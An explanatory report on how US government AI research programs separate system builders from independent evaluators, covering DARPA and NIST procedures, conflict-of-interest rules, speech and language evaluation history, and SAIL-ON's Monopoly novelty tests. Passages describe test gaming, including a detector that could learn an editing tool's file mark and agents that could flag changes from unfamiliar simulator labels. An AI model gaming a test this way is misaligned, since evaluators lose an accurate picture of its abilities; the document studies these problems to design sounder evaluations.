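# Separating AI developers from independent evaluators in government research programs

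## How a research program divides building from testing

Government agencies that fund artificial intelligence (AI) research often hire one group of organizations to build systems and a separate group to design and run the tests. Three U.S. agencies do this regularly. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds it for the intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute, runs tests for its own programs and for other agencies. Much of this work follows the common task method, in which many teams work on the same problem with shared data and one public metric, and the organizers periodically test their systems on withheld data.

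The case for separating building from testing is that developers who grade their own work have a reason to grade generously, especially if their next contract depends on the result. But the separation costs money and keeps apart people who could learn from each other. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from using outside evaluators and how much comes from developers not seeing the test in advance.

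### From solicitation to final score

Suppose DARPA wants software that detects forged photographs. A program manager starts by publishing a call for proposals known as a broad agency announcement. In its guide to these announcements, DARPA (2023) reserves them for basic and applied research, where it can expect proposals with different technical approaches. The manager sets out goals and metrics and divides the work into technical areas (TAs), numbered parts of the program with their own contracts. In this imaginary program TA1 is for building detectors and TA2 is for testing them. The teams that win TA1 contracts are the performers. The test and evaluation (T&E) team holds TA2: it designs the tests, holds the test data, runs the detectors and scores them. (DARPA often calls every funded team a performer, testers included. The narrower sense, builders only, is more useful here.)

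Potential applicants can meet the program manager and look for partners at a Proposers Day. If the manager tells one applicant anything about the program's goals, the manager must tell all of them. Reviewers then judge the proposals on technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and realistic cost.

The agency may select the test and evaluation (T&E) team through the same competition as the builders or appoint it directly. For *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA kept evaluation out of the competition and reserved it for government laboratories and federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run under government sponsorship. Such bodies are convenient evaluators because restrictions on competing with industry usually prevent them from bidding for the builders' contracts.

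The T&E team collects 2,000 photographs, half of them forged, and gives the performers 1,800 of them, labeled as real or forged. Every six months the performers submit their detectors, and the T&E team runs them on 100 of the photographs it kept back and returns a score out of 100. At the end of the phase, it runs each detector once on the remaining 100, which have not been used in any earlier test. DARPA typically writes later phases into its contracts as options and decides whether to fund them based partly on progress toward the program's goals. A difference of a few points on a test can therefore affect whether a performer gets another year of funding.

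### Five roles inside one word

"Separation" sounds like a single decision. In practice it bundles five roles, and a program can hand each of them to a different party.

| Role | In the imaginary program | Danger if a performer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | The T&E team chooses the kinds of forgery and the metric | The performer picks the kinds its detector handles well |
| Holding the data | The T&E team keeps 200 photographs to itself | The performer tunes its detector to them |
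| Running the systems | The T&E team runs each detector on its own machines | The performer reruns a bad test, or has staff correct answers by hand |
| Scoring | The T&E team compares answers with the key | The performer drops awkward cases or settles doubtful ones in its own favor |
| Paying the evaluator | DARPA pays under a separate contract | The evaluator needs the performer's goodwill for its next job |

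Many real arrangements mix these. An evaluator can send out the 100 photographs without the answers and let performers run their detectors at home. This saves engineering work, since nobody has to make four teams' software run on the evaluator's computer, but the performers can then study the photographs. The stricter alternative is sequestered data, meaning test data that never leave the evaluator, so performers must submit their systems to be tested. A university might also write the test while a government laboratory runs it. The laboratory could then score carefully and still produce a misleading result because the university chose the wrong photographs.

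A test and evaluation (T&E) team on a DARPA contract is independent of the performers who build the system, but not of DARPA, which funds it. The program manager who oversees the team presumably wants the program to succeed.

### What can go wrong with a score

The 2,000 photographs fall into three sets. The 1,800 that performers receive are the training set. The 100 on which they get a score every six months are the test set: hidden data, but data that return some information during development. The last 100 are the holdout set, which the evaluator uses only for a final check. (Usage varies. Many machine-learning papers call the middle set "validation" data and keep "test" for the last.)

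A system overfits when it does well on a particular dataset by fitting that dataset's accidental features, and so does worse on new data of the same kind. For example, if one camera took most of the forged photographs in a training set, a detector may learn to treat that camera's traces as signs of forgery. It might then classify 99% of the training photographs correctly but only 80% of the hidden ones. This can happen without any cheating, and testing on hidden data reveals it immediately.

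Adaptive overfitting is harder to see because a team overfits to the hidden test set itself, through the scores it gets back from repeated submissions. Suppose a detector is correct on 80% of photographs in general. Its score on sets of 100 photographs will vary with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so a score of 76 or 84 would not be unusual. If a team submits 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 87. The same version will average 80 on the holdout set, because the extra seven points came from selecting for luck. Real versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the gap, but deliberately tuning each version to the last score can widen it.

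A system is over-specialized when it does well on one kind of test at the expense of other kinds it was meant to handle. If all 100 test photographs show one person's face pasted onto another's body, a team may produce a detector that scores 90 on new photographs of pasted faces but 55 on photographs from which someone has erased an object. A holdout set of more pasted faces will not reveal the problem, so the evaluator has to think to include photographs with erased objects.

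A team can also game the test, which means raising its score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. If the T&E team saved all its forgeries with the same editing software, a performer could write a rule that looks for that software's mark in the file and ignores the picture. The detector would score perfectly on the test but be useless outside it. This can happen without breaking the research program's rules, and the performer may not even intend it, since a learning system can find the mark on its own.

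The last problem is contamination, which occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Suppose 30 of the 100 photographs came from a public website about famous hoaxes, and a performer had already trained its detector on that site. The detector gets those 30 right from memory and 80% of the other 70, so it scores 86 rather than 80. If the holdout photographs came from the same site, the holdout score will be inflated too and won't reveal the error.

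These problems need different remedies. A fresh holdout set detects adaptive overfitting, but it can miss the other problems if the evaluator drew it from the same source as the test set. Sequestration stops performers from studying the photographs, but it doesn't help if copies were already public. Each of these problems lowers validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability people take it to measure. A badly chosen test also lowers validity, even if nobody has overfitted or gamed it.

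### The rules on conflicts of interest

US procurement rules call the wrong combination of roles an organizational conflict of interest. These conflicts are covered in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. The subpart applies to nonprofit organizations as well as companies, which matters because nonprofits run many of the centers that do evaluation. Section 9.505-3, on evaluation services, bars a contractor from evaluating its own offers to the government, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. Although the section is about bids, the same worry applies to test scores.

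DARPA brings the subpart into its research programs by citing it in solicitations. In the SAIL-ON announcement, DARPA required every proposer to disclose any facts about itself, its subcontractors or its consultants that might amount to a conflict of interest, and to submit a plan for dealing with them. The plan had to address both unfair competitive advantage and conflicting roles that might bias the proposer's judgment. The government could accept the plan, ask for more information or grant a waiver, and it could reject a proposer who failed to disclose. The announcement offered cooperative agreements and other flexible instruments as well as ordinary procurement contracts, and the duty to disclose applied to all proposals.

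DARPA itself also bars an organization from being a technical performer while it provides DARPA with scientific, engineering and technical assistance or similar support. These support contractors help program managers run their programs, which can expose them to competing teams' plans. Proposers must declare any such support they currently provide to any DARPA office, or provided within the year before the proposal.

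The program manager largely decides how far to separate building from testing, because neither rule generally bans an organization from doing both in the same program. DARPA's policy is aimed at support contractors, and a T&E team with its own technical area is not necessarily one. The FAR mostly lets officials decide how to avoid, neutralize or mitigate a conflict. SAIL-ON allowed an organization to bid both to create tests and to build systems, provided it explained how its own system would gain no advantage.

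The separation is stricter for major weapons programs. Under DoD's *Class Deviation* (2026), which contains the current defense supplement to the FAR, support work includes developing test requirements, evaluating test data and carrying out independent verification. A firm that does such work on a weapon generally may not help develop or produce it, except where the department needs the firm's expertise and can still get objective advice from it. These provisions do not cover AI research programs of the kind described above.

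These rules are being rewritten. A 2025 executive order called for a FAR containing only what statute requires or sound procurement needs. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, is issuing interim replacement texts first and formal rules after public comment, according to the law firm Schwabe in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. Since February 17, 2026, a DoD order has required defense contracting officers, including DARPA's, to use the interim Part 9 instead of the codified one. The defense supplement issued with that order still cites subpart 9.5 and several of its sections by number, so the citation in a DARPA solicitation still refers to rules in force. The Council proposed a permanent Part 9 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), noted that the Council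 had given no date for final rules.

The conflict rules may also move from Part 9 to a new subpart 3.12 under a January 2025 proposal to implement a statute on organizational conflicts (Federal Register, 2025). The Council left that proposal out of its September 2025 overhaul of Part 3 and deferred it to a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. An earlier attempt at revision was withdrawn in 2021, so this one may not succeed either.

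The 2025 proposal usefully distinguishes biased ground rules, unequal access to information and impaired objectivity, whether or not it takes effect. In the photograph program, a performer would have biased the ground rules by writing the test, gained unequal access to information by holding the hidden photographs, and had impaired objectivity when scoring its own detector. Procurement lawyers, who were thinking about contracts, arrived at much the same division of roles as test designers.

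### Three views of what separation buys

Some people hold that independent evaluators keep results trustworthy, because developers who control any part of a test will skew it, knowingly or not. If they are right, developers' own tests should give higher scores than outsiders' tests of the same systems, even when the developers use fresh data. Gaming should also become rarer once an outsider takes over the testing.

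Others credit reliable scores to hidden test data, regardless of who runs the test. On this view, a developer who locks away 100 photographs and looks at the score only once will get about the same result as a government laboratory. Scores should then hold up on new data if the test set stayed hidden and submissions were few, and be inflated if test items leaked, no matter how independent the evaluator was.

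The remaining view is that strict separation does more harm than good. Evaluators who have little contact with the research choose narrow measures, and builders who cannot inspect a test cannot point out its mistakes. If this view is right, there should be little overfitting for separation to prevent, strictly divided programs should show more over-specialization, and faulty test items should survive for years because nobody outside the T&E team has seen them.

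## The case for an independent evaluator: speech and language research at DARPA and NIST

The history of speech and language research supports the view that independent evaluators keep results trustworthy. The field develops software that transcribes speech, translates text or extracts facts from documents. It lost U.S. government funding in the 1960s and 1970s, after a prominent critic accused it of deceiving its funders. The funding returned in the mid-1980s, when DARPA began a program in which NIST, rather than the developers, scored the systems.

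### Pierce's attacks and the loss of funding

John Pierce was a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report persuaded the U.S. government to stop funding research on machine translation. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, the linguist Mark Liberman (2010) points out that the committee did want support for language research, as long as it was basic science. Pierce thought engineers should wait until the scientific foundations were in place.

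Pierce was ruder about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, he compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He also thought the field was learning nothing, and called its work "an experience, not an experiment." In his description, the typical researcher spent a lot of money on an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and gained no reliable knowledge.

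DARPA began funding a speech understanding program in 1972, but judged it a failure and ended it after three years. Liberman (2015) writes in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* that the U.S. then had no research funding for speech recognition or machine translation until 1986. He presumably means public funding, since IBM worked on automatic dictation for much of that time.

### Wayne's restart

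Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a new speech recognition program in 1985 or 1986 (Liberman gives both dates). According to Liberman, Wayne answered each of Pierce's criticisms. To guard against deceit, NIST would act as a neutral agent and apply an objective metric to data shared by all the teams. To make sure that people learned something, the program required each team to reveal its methods to DARPA and its rivals when it presented its results.

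On Liberman's account, the common task method began as protection against fraud, or at least against the suspicion of it. DARPA seems at first to have wanted mainly to convince skeptics, and discovered only later that regular testing was also a good way to manage research. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

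Hardly anyone liked independent evaluation at first. Skeptics said that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Researchers complained that the constant tests made them feel like they were back in first grade.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A cycle began with an evaluation plan, which defined the task and the metric. Its drafters consulted the researchers before publishing it, so developers had some say in the test without controlling it. NIST wrote the scoring software and also released it at the start. For speech recognition, the usual metric is word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "note to self buy paper towels" and the system returns "note to shelf buy towels", one of the six words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 33%.

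The teams then received training data and a practice test with the answers. Because they also had the scoring software, they could test themselves whenever they liked. Liberman notes that researchers who had objected to official tests twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The evaluator held back the data for the official test.

Teams might see the official test for only a few days. *Message Understanding Conference* (Grishman and Sundheim, 1996) gives the timetable for one evaluation of systems that extract facts from news articles. At the start of September 1995, the organizers told participants that their systems would have to find changes of company executives. Four weeks later they sent out the test articles, with results due by the end of that week. Participants had to leave their systems unchanged once the articles arrived. The organizers had to trust them to do so because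 the systems stayed on the participants' own computers, though the short window limited how much anyone could change.

The cycle ended with a workshop, where the teams explained how their systems worked and what had gone wrong. In *Evaluation Driven Research*, John Prange describes how techniques spread through these workshops in TIPSTER, a government text-processing program he helped to found. After one team reported a successful technique, several others would report at the next workshop, six months later, that they had built it into their own systems.

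### How the programs divided the roles

The organizers of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a DARPA-supported series that began in 1987, worked out their division of roles by trial and error. *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman, 1993) reports that before the series began, researchers built a language system and debugged it on examples, some of which they had made up, and had no notion of a blind test on unseen data.

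A Navy laboratory in San Diego hosted the first conference. Six groups demonstrated their systems on Navy messages about ship sightings and then tried to get them working on two messages they had not seen before. Nobody had defined a task on which to score the systems. At the participants' request, the 1989 conference included a defined task, which was to fill in a template recording who did what, when and where. But each group scored its own answers by hand, and the groups applied the guidelines so differently that they agreed on the need for a more objective procedure.

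In 1991 fifteen systems processed news reports about terrorism in Latin America. The Navy laboratory divided its collection into 1,300 reports for development and three test sets of about 100 each. It used one test set for a rehearsal and another for the official test, and saved the third for the following year. The laboratory wrote the answers for the test reports and for 100 of the development reports, and left the participants to write the other 1,200. A new program did most of the scoring, and a person ruled on answers that did not match the key. Volunteers from two of the sites worked together to produce the official scores. Developers were therefore still doing some of the grading, although each no longer graded its own system by itself.

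TIPSTER was stricter about grading. DARPA and several intelligence agencies began planning it in 1989, after people working on text had envied DARPA's speech program and decided to copy it. *Evaluation of Related NLP Research* (Sundheim and Carlson, 1992) describes the first-year test, in which human analysts wrote the answer key and pairs of analysts scored doubtful answers without knowing whose system had produced them. Such answers included "GE" where the key had "General Electric" and "Yesterday, Citibank" where it had "Citibank", both of which got partial credit. A scorer who wanted a system to do well could easily have been more generous, and hiding the names removes that temptation no matter who employs the scorer.

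The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST runs, started as a companion to TIPSTER and tested search systems on its document-finding tasks. Each task had 50 test cases, and the collection eventually grew to more than a million documents. That was too many to check against every request, so assessors judged a pool drawn from the documents the competing systems had retrieved. The answer key therefore depends partly on the systems being tested, even though the evaluator is not on any of the teams.

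DARPA's GALE program, which ran from 2006 to 2011, tried to translate and sift large amounts of foreign speech and text, especially Arabic and Mandarin Chinese. NIST was its independent evaluator and tested the translations every year, as NIST's *Past Projects* records. The score was the number of edits needed to make a system's output fluent and accurate. If a system wrote "The minister arrive Cairo yesterday", an editor would have to make two edits, changing "arrive" to "arrived" and inserting "in". Deciding whether a sentence needs an edit takes judgment, and an editor on the developer's payroll might let an awkward phrase stand. Who employs the scorer therefore matters more here than it does for word error rate, where anyone with the same transcript and software will get the same number.

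An outside organization, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania, has collected and annotated data for several NIST evaluations, according to LDC's *NIST Evaluations*.

### An awkward comparison

An outside evaluator can also choose comparisons that the developers might prefer to avoid. In 1992 DARPA was funding three machine translation projects, for French, Spanish and Japanese, and a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, ran the test. White (1992), in *The DARPA Methodology*, explains how the company made results comparable across the three languages. It took English newspaper articles about mergers, had professionals translate them into each language, and had the systems translate them back into English. Readers who knew none of the source languages then answered multiple-choice questions about the output. Separate panels of professional translators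 graded the translations for quality.

The company also gave the same test to existing translation systems and nonprofessional human translators. One of the existing systems, a Spanish pilot version of SYSTRAN, led to so few reading errors that White called the result something of a surprise. Another, SPANAM, did best on quality without human help. Researchers reporting only their own progress could have left out both systems.

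Planning Research Corporation was an independent evaluator of machine translation because it had no system in the test. However, it had competed in information extraction, another part of the same small research community, when it entered its own system in the 1991 Message Understanding Conference.

### Six years as the evaluation team

NIST staff served for six years as the Independent Evaluation Team for two DARPA programs for soldiers, ASSIST and TRANSTAC. *Lessons Learned in Evaluating DARPA Advanced Military Technologies* (Schlenoff, Weiss and Steves, 2010) describes both programs and the lessons from them. ASSIST used sensors worn by soldiers to help them recall and report what had happened on a mission. TRANSTAC was for devices that would let an English speaker and a speaker of another language talk without an interpreter. NIST ran eight evaluations across the two programs, covering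 the work of twelve research teams. Each evaluation involved more than 60 people. NIST tested the TRANSTAC devices as complete systems and also tested their speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis separately. If a conversation broke down, the separate results could help show which part was responsible.

NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* (2011) opens with the joke that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from a rigged demo." Its lessons are mostly about planning. Mistakes in test design are difficult and expensive to correct later, and evaluators have to adjust their plans when the program's goals change or they learn more about what users need.

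The NIST team also described a balance between a test setting that shows a system in the best possible light and one that is as realistic as possible. There are legitimate reasons to make an early test easy. If a translation device fails in a noisy street, the developers learn that it fails in noise but not much about how well it translates. Still, the people who choose the setting have a lot of influence over the result. An evaluator with no stake in any of the devices is less likely to choose it for the wrong reasons, although the program manager who pays the evaluator may have a preference.

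NIST still does this work. It evaluated systems for DARPA's program on cross-cultural dialogue until 2025. In 2026 it launched a voluntary service that tests AI models on blind data in a sequestered environment, a stricter arrangement than MUC's. The first tasks are in image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### Did the systems get better?

*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate in DARPA's speech recognition tests on broadcast news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. This is a drop of one-sixth in a year, a pace that would halve the error rate in a little under four years. Two results are too few to establish a trend, and a new test can be easier or harder than the last one. But the figures are consistent with the general pattern Liberman describes, in which errors fall by a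 roughly fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. For recorded telephone conversations, progress stalled around 2000 with error rates of 20–30%, and resumed later.

Progress in the Message Understanding Conferences is harder to judge because the organizers kept changing the task. They measured recall, the share of the facts in the answer key that a system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were right. In 1993 the best system had an overall recall of 57% and a precision of 64%. In 1995 the best score on one task was 96% recall and 97% precision, but that task only required finding names, dates and amounts of money, which is much easier than working out who had formed a joint venture with whom.

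The 1991 and 1992 conferences offer the cleanest comparison because they used the same terrorism task. In *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences*, Sundheim and Chinchor (1993) found that nearly all the returning systems improved, even though the second test was harder and the scoring penalized invented answers more heavily. Sundheim and Chinchor helped run the conferences, but they had no obvious reason to favor one participant over another. A larger doubt is how much of the improvement would carry over to other tasks, since the returning teams had spent an extra year on reports of terrorism in nine countries and some of what they learned would have applied only to those reports.

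The people writing the answer keys also made mistakes. On TIPSTER's articles about microchip manufacturing, experienced analysts had an error rate of about 33% when scored against a colleague's reconciled version, while the best machine's error rate was 62%. Even a fair independent evaluator can mark a correct answer wrong in a task like this.

### How much of this came from separation?

Along with NIST, Wayne introduced shared data, a common metric, workshops and, soon, reliable funding. Nobody ran the same program without an independent evaluator, so the improvement in error rates alone cannot show that separation worked. Some of the details do help distinguish the causes.

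IBM is the hardest case for the view that the independent evaluator deserves the credit, because the researchers there graded their own work. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets, with fixed automatic metrics, well before DARPA adopted the idea. Liberman treats this as the origin of the method and says it offered a nearly deceit-proof way out of Pierce's trap. The group's procedure left little room for discretion, and IBM was paying for a working dictation machine, so it had little use for a flattering score.

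The scoring problems of 1989 support the same conclusion. Chinchor and colleagues say only that the groups scored answers differently, not that developers scored their own systems too generously. The remedy was mostly standardization, through a common scoring program with detailed rules, which participants then also used to check their own progress. An independent scorer working from the vague 1989 guidelines would have scored all teams consistently, which would have helped, but would still have had to invent rules along the way.

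Much of the daily benefit also came from tests that developers ran on their own systems. The hourly self-testing that Liberman describes needed public data and free scoring software, and NIST's only role in it was writing the software. Most of the field eventually kept the shared data but stopped using the neutral agent. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 language-processing conference used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at a 2010 conference used published data and published evaluation methods. Most researchers in this field score their own systems, but Liberman thinks that the wider practice has still mostly avoided glamour and deceit.

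Money may explain part of the improvement, since TIPSTER alone received more than $5 million in supplementary funds in early 1992. But it can't explain all of it, because many groups took part without a contract. They came for the data, the comparison with rivals and the workshops. Prange counted over 100 institutions in TIPSTER's own tests and the conferences connected with it. He also conceded that some of the advances would have happened without the program.

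An independent evaluator did not prevent every problem with the data. When the Navy laboratory split its terrorism reports in 1991, it removed exact duplicates but ignored that several reports could describe the same attack. A system could therefore be tested on an attack that its developers had already studied in another newspaper's report. The laboratory, which held the test data, had introduced a mild form of contamination.

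The evaluations may also have pushed researchers toward narrow work. Sundheim and Chinchor wrote that taking part required so much effort that researchers needed discipline to resist quick, task-specific fixes. Prange retold the story of the man who looks for his lost watch under a street light because the light is better there, and warned that a metric attracts attention in the same way. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), the information scientist Karen Sparck Jones questioned the assumptions behind these controlled tests more generally.

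The comparison between teams still depended on an evaluator who stood apart from them. Somebody had to hold the hidden test data, and the teams would have had good reason to object if one of their rivals had held it. A laboratory working alone can lock away its own test set, as IBM could, but a competition needs a third party. NIST and the Navy laboratory filled that role.

People outside the field also believed the results. Pierce had told funders that speech researchers were fooling them, and perhaps themselves. Good scores from those researchers would have been weak evidence against him, however careful their work. Scores from NIST were stronger evidence, and Liberman says that DARPA could use the record of gradual progress to justify stable funding for decades, even when the technology had no popular application. This testimony comes from people sympathetic to the program. Liberman was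 the founding director of the data consortium that supplied many of the evaluations, and Church was one of the researchers whose methods prospered under the new system. But a neutral evaluator very likely made a difference to an audience worried about deceit.

Most of this history concerns whether results were believed, not whether they were accurate. The 1991 conference came closest to testing accuracy directly. Each site used the common software to score its own answers for its presentation, and the volunteers then produced official scores for the same answers. The difference between the two sets of scores would measure how leniently developers grade themselves when they have clear rules to follow.

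## The case for outsiders who invent the test: SAIL-ON and DARPA's prize challenges

In the speech and language evaluations, developers knew the task in advance, and only the examples in the official test were new to them. Some researchers think outsiders should also invent the problems. Developers will prepare for any kind of problem they know to expect, and they already know what to expect from problems they write themselves.

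DARPA built its SAIL-ON program, which ran from 2019 to 2023, on this idea. The program funded agents (programs that act in a game or another simulated world) that could cope when their world suddenly changed. An agent had to detect the change and adjust while it was still playing, without being retrained by its developers.

### A blind spot shared by system and test

DARPA used "novelty" to mean any situation that breaks a stated or unstated assumption about the agents in a world, their surroundings or how they interact. It criticized earlier research partly because the people developing the solutions had also created the novelty.

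Suppose a team builds a chess program to cope with changed rules and tests it by changing how the knight moves. The team designed the program with changed moves in mind, so the program probably has some way of learning them. If the team never thought about a board with an extra column, the program may well have no way of handling one, and the team will not test for it either. This can happen to honest developers. Hiding the test data does not help, because even if the team hid 1,000 test games, all of them would involve a change to how the knight moves.

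Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) make the same argument looking back on the program in *Introduction to open-world AI*. One of the four authors, Ted Senator, was the program manager named in the 2019 solicitation. They write that designers had frequently evaluated their own agents, and that such experiments give a false picture of how an agent will cope with real surprises. SAIL-ON therefore put what they call a firewall between evaluators and agent designers, and required every agent to be tested in several different domains, such as a board game and a video game.

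### Three technical areas

SAIL-ON had three technical areas (TAs). TA1 teams invented novelties and wrote software (novelty generators) to insert them into a domain, while TA2 teams built the agents. TA3, a government team, checked the agents independently and prepared a final test in a military setting. DARPA planned to have only one TA1 team per domain and to test each agent in more than one domain, so that no single team's choice of novelties would determine an agent's results.

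DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and the recognition of objects in images. Holder and colleagues report that by the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in the military domain and three others. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring for an early military scenario. An agent earned one point for destroying its target in time without friendly casualties, half a point if the target and all friendly forces survived, and nothing if it lost friendly forces or ran out of time. An agent could therefore earn half a point by breaking off a mission that no longer made sense.

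In section III.D.1 of the solicitation, DARPA went beyond the usual conflict-of-interest rules. Anyone bidding both to invent tests and to build agents had to show that its own agent would gain no advantage. DARPA wanted to be fair to the other agent teams, and it also worried that a generator might subtly and unintentionally favor its maker's approach. It suggested that the bidder could either keep its agent researchers from passing information to its test inventors or promise to have its agent tested only in other organizations' domains. The second option looks much safer, since the first depends on colleagues not talking to each other.

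DARPA also required the teams on either side of the firewall to cooperate. Every contract required teams in different technical areas to share information and to sign agreements to do so within three months of the award. Agent teams had to send the test inventors their results and their opinions of the novelty generators. Everyone met about every six months, and the two groups kept a shared list of the types of novelty, so agent developers knew these types but not the specific novelties in the tests.

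The solicitation was less strict in one respect than later practice. It said that the inventors would give their generators to the agent teams for use in evaluation. Sharing the generators for the real tests would have left little hidden from those teams. In practice, the Monopoly team kept its evaluation generator private.

### Changing the rules of Monopoly

That team worked at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Its simulator was GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments). *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the test as it worked early in the program.

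In Monopoly, players buy the properties they land on and charge rent to anyone who lands there later. A player who owns every property of one color can build houses on them and charge far more. The two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, share a color, so a player normally needs both before building on either. One of the example novelties repaints Boardwalk lime green, a color no other property has. Boardwalk's owner can then build on it immediately, so an agent that understands the game should value it more than before.

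Another example adds a third die. With two dice, a player on Park Place reaches Boardwalk on the next roll only by throwing two ones, which has a probability of 1/36. With three dice, the lowest possible roll is three, so the probability is zero. An agent that keeps calculating with two dice will misjudge how much rent to expect.

After an agent team submitted its agent, the evaluators checked that it ran without crashing. The agent then played a long series of Monopoly games against three preprogrammed opponents. The early games followed the normal rules. At a later point that the agent team could not know in advance, the evaluators introduced one novelty and kept it until the end of the series. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and keep trying to win. The evaluators repeated the series many times for each novelty because a single game depends heavily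 on luck.

DARPA had said that it preferred generators that produced unpredictable situations to ones that picked from a long list. GNOME mostly picked from a list of roughly 45 to 50 novelties, although some had a random element, such as a new number of dice in every game. A list this short has to stay secret, because a team that had seen it could write a special case for each entry.

The evaluators did, however, publish an example generator so that teams could test themselves. They also occasionally released a few novelties they had already used, to help the teams improve before the next evaluation, which would use the ones still hidden. An inventor can check whether a new rule matters by having an ordinary agent play many games with and without it and comparing the win rates, as in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023).

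*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes the secrecy from the perspective of a team being evaluated. The team's agent detected 73.8% of the Monopoly novelties and raised no false alarms. To prevent adaptive overfitting, the evaluators did not tell the team which novelties the agent had missed, since the team could have tailored the agent to those cases and inflated a later score. This also prevented the team from finding out what had gone wrong. The team could see that the agent's win rate did not always fall when it missed a change, so some of the missed changes may not have required a response.

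Some shortcuts remained possible despite the secrecy. An agent sees the game as data from the simulator, where a new rule might appear as an unfamiliar label. The agent could report a change whenever it saw such a label, without understanding anything about Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas asked teams not to exploit such cues and said that an element of good faith is always necessary, but they describe no way to enforce the request.

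### Results by type of novelty

The most detailed published comparison comes from Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Their agent looked one move ahead and estimated the value of each resulting position, using prices, rents and dice probabilities that it updated when it detected a change. It played 100 games in each trial, and a rule changed at some point during them.

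The evaluators used three types of novelty at this stage. A class novelty adds a new kind of object or action. An attribute novelty changes a feature of something that already exists, such as a rent. A representation novelty changes how things are arranged, such as the order of properties on the board. The table gives percentages, with the best competitor's result after the slash.

| Novelty | Trials with correct detection (%) | Games won (%) |
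|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 / 64 |
| Class, easy | 40 / 20 | 71 / 58 |
| Class, medium | 47 / 20 | 65 / 62 |
| Class, hard | 48 / 24 | 29 / 43 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 / 80 | 70 / 62 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 / 90 | 94 / 69 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 / 20 | 62 / 46 |
| Representation, easy | 52 / 3 | 75 / 58 |
| Representation, medium | 32 / 13 | 78 / 51 |
| Representation, hard | 32 / 20 | 82 / 68 |

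The row for hard class novelties is the most useful. The agent was clearly better than its competitor at ordinary Monopoly, but under these changes its win rate fell from 76% to 29%, well below the competitor's. Anyone who tested the two agents only on the normal game would have picked the wrong one for these conditions.

In other rows, the agent won more games under the "hard" representation novelties than under the "easy" ones, and so did its competitor. Holder and colleagues list among the program's lessons that nobody found a clear way to measure a novelty's difficulty in advance, and that the difficulty depends a great deal on the agent. An evaluator who invents new problems every year therefore can't be sure that they are as hard as last year's, which makes progress difficult to measure.

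The agent also won 94% of its games under medium attribute novelties, far more than under the normal rules. It may have exploited the new rules cleverly, or the new rules may have suited it. The program's main measure of adaptation at the time could not distinguish between these explanations, because it divided the agent's win rate after the change by an ordinary agent's win rate before the change. If an ordinary agent wins 64% of normal games and the new agent wins 80% of changed ones, the score is 80/64 = 1.25, even if the change made winning easier for everybody.

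The program's final set of metrics dealt with this by comparing both agents on the changed game. The score is the new agent's result divided by the sum of the two results. If both win 80% of the changed games, the score is 80/(80 + 80) = 0.5, which correctly shows no advantage.

Detecting a change and coping with it were also separate abilities. The agent noticed only a third of the medium and hard representation novelties but still won about 80% of the games. Holder and colleagues found the same pattern across the program, and report that some agents with no ability to adapt did well because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed. A high win rate on an outsider's hidden problem can therefore mean either that the agent adapted or that the change did not affect it.

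Two years later, *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reported results for a newer agent from the same two universities, Arizona State and Tufts. The evaluators, who knew nothing about how the agent worked, ran at least 600 series of 100 games. They used more than 60 novelties, all unknown to the agent's developers. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except a fifth of those in one category, hard changes to the relationships between properties. The developers attributed the misses to rules that took effect only after a player had bought all the green properties. These are expensive, and sometimes the agent never bought them all.

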